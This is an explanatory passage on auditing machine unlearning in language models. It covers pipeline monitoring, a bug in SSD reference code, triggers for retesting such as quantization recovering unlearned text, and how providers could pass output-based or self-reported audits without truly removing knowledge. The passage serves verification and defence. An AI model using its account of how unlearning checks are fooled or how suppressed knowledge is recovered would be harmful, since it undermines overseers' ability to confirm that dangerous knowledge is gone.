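Small models train quickly enough that a developer can keep one as a fixed standard and run the whole pipeline on it every week and after every software update. In Lanyon and colleagues' experiments, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU took about ten minutes. At that rate, a developer could train 59 separate models in about ten hours, not counting unlearning and testing. Twenty weekly runs would provide enough points for a usable chart within five months.

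Such a chart could reveal corrupted data, a changed software library or a bug. Lanyon and colleagues found a bug in the reference code for SSD, a method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set. The code averaged the gradients in each batch and then squared the average, when it should have squared each example's gradient before averaging. The result therefore depended on how the examples were shuffled, although SSD should give the same result every time. Repeated runs on one small model would expose this bug.

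Their repair also shows why a bug fix needs change control. They ran the corrected code with the old settings, and acknowledge that the method needs retuning. In the tests that removed a whole class, the standard deviation of accuracy on that class across trained models rose from about 0.3 points to 21. A developer who installed the corrected code as routine maintenance would have had a much less predictable pipeline.

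A developer can use a stable chart for a small model to rule out faults in the code, data and tests, and then look for the cause of an unusual large-model result in the model itself. The chart can't show that the pipeline works on a large model, because a failure might appear only at 70 billion parameters or involve a router that the small model doesn't have.

### Events that should reopen the file

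An unlearned model can become unsafe without any change to it or to the pipeline, because someone finds a better way to recover the knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that 4-bit rounding could restore unlearned text, developers who had tested only at full precision had a reason to test their released models again. The developer should reopen the file after any of these events:

- Researchers publish a new recovery technique or greatly improve an old one.
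- Somebody extracts target knowledge from a released version.
- The developer finds an error in the test code, or finds the test questions in the training data.
- A supplier discloses that a corpus or model contained more target material than the records show.
- A new compression format or fine-tuning tool becomes popular with users.

When a new recovery technique appears, the developer would first confirm that it can recover the knowledge from a suppressed model, such as one trained only to refuse, and then try it on the reference model. If it succeeds there too, the old acceptance tests were too weak, and every model that relied on them needs testing again. These tests are possible only if the developer has kept the weights. The original weights still contain the dangerous knowledge, so they need secure storage.

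Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer should demand a wider safety margin before releasing them.

### Who controls the evidence?

The developer has an interest in passing these tests, so an outsider may want to check the result. If the outsider can examine only the model's answers, the check depends on responses the developer controls. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed with image classifiers that a developer could pass three such checks about 97% of the time without removing the knowledge from the model's internal representations.

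They propose comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models instead. Their verifier measures changes in which units are active, how far each image's representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours have changed, and how well it still fits among similar images. At least two of these measures must change more for the forgotten images than for matched images the model should keep, and the difference must be larger than chance would explain. The verifier was correct on 98.9% of genuine requests to remove a class and 94.9% of those to remove individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

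The matched images are needed because any update changes a model's activations somewhat. Without them, accuracy in one experiment fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images.

Zhou and colleagues also tested providers that carried out only part of a request. When the provider removed a quarter of the requested images, the verifier accepted the result in 6.8% of cases for classes and 3.7% for individual images. When it removed three quarters, the acceptance rates were 84.2% and 64.7%. A pass is therefore good evidence that the provider removed a substantial share of the requested images, but only weak evidence that it removed them all.

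The method also assumes that the auditor receives activations from the real model, and the experiments don't include language models. In a language model, a change in activations may not mean that the knowledge is gone. RMU works by disturbing activations, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge it had seemed to remove. An auditor of language models would still need a relearning test.

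Tiwary and colleagues ask whether the provider itself can produce evidence of a deletion. For each answer **y** to a question **x**, their audit compares the probability of every token under the original and unlearned models:

$$G=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\Big]$$

Each probability depends on the question and the preceding tokens, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. G should be large for the forget set and near zero for the retain set. Tiwary and colleagues define auditability as how well G separates the two sets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A high forgetting score doesn't guarantee high auditability. On the Harry Potter books, DPO scored 0.81 on forgetting but only 0.66 on auditability.

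Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy with two stages. If a method's auditability is low, they train the unlearned model further until G passes a set value on the forget set. The deployed system then writes its answers with the original model and uses the unlearned model to reject drafts with a high G. Average auditability on the Harry Potter books rose from 0.81 to 0.99. But the provider can train for this score directly, so it is poor evidence of anything else, and the original model, with all its knowledge, remains part of the system. Tiwary and colleagues warn against using the method on models with public weights. On news articles, the remedy also lowered the average retained score from 0.57 to 0.38.

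A stronger arrangement would give an independent auditor access to the weights. The auditor would confirm that the weights' fingerprint matches that of the released version, choose the questions, and run the relearning test. The provider could still supply its log, but the verdict wouldn't depend on it.

### How often should an auditor test?

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat this as a game between an auditor and a company that must delete personal data. The company chooses ε from the mathematical definition of certified unlearning. A larger ε means less thorough deletion, which preserves more of the model's quality but is easier to detect. The auditor chooses the number of inspections *m*, each at cost *c*, and imposes a fine *p* if any inspection fails. In the simplified version, the chance of detection is

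$$1-e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

and the auditor's best number of inspections, when ε is greater than c/p, is

$$m^*=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{c}$$

If the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection, the auditor should carry out about seven inspections when ε is 0.1, but only three when it is 1. Detection is still more likely when ε is 1, at 95% compared with 50%, because the violation is more obvious. The auditor can also reduce inspections as deletion requests increase, if fines are high and requests are already numerous, because the company responds to the extra work by deleting less thoroughly, which makes it easier to catch.

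Lin and colleagues also find that the auditor always does better overall by announcing the number of inspections in advance. But announcing it can lead to less thorough deletion if the auditor cares much more about fines and costs than about compliance.

These results don't give a usable testing frequency for hazardous knowledge. The unlearning pipelines that developers use on large language models have no known ε, and the simulations used a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters. The auditor's payoff includes revenue from fines but not the harm from someone recovering a dangerous procedure. Including that harm could make the best number of inspections much higher.

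The detection formula also assumes that inspections are independent, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for repeated tests of one model. If every inspection uses direct questions, ten inspections can all miss a fact that a sentence-completion prompt would reveal. An auditor would usually learn more by trying a different attack than by repeating the same one.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 5% of compliant models and a single failure counts as a violation, seven independent tests would wrongly fail about 30% of them. The auditor should therefore set one error rate for the whole group of tests. To keep that rate at 5%, each test could wrongly fail only about 0.7% of compliant models. Publishing the schedule and the types of attack in advance would do little harm, but the auditor should keep the test questions secret, because a developer who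 knows them can tune the pipeline to pass.
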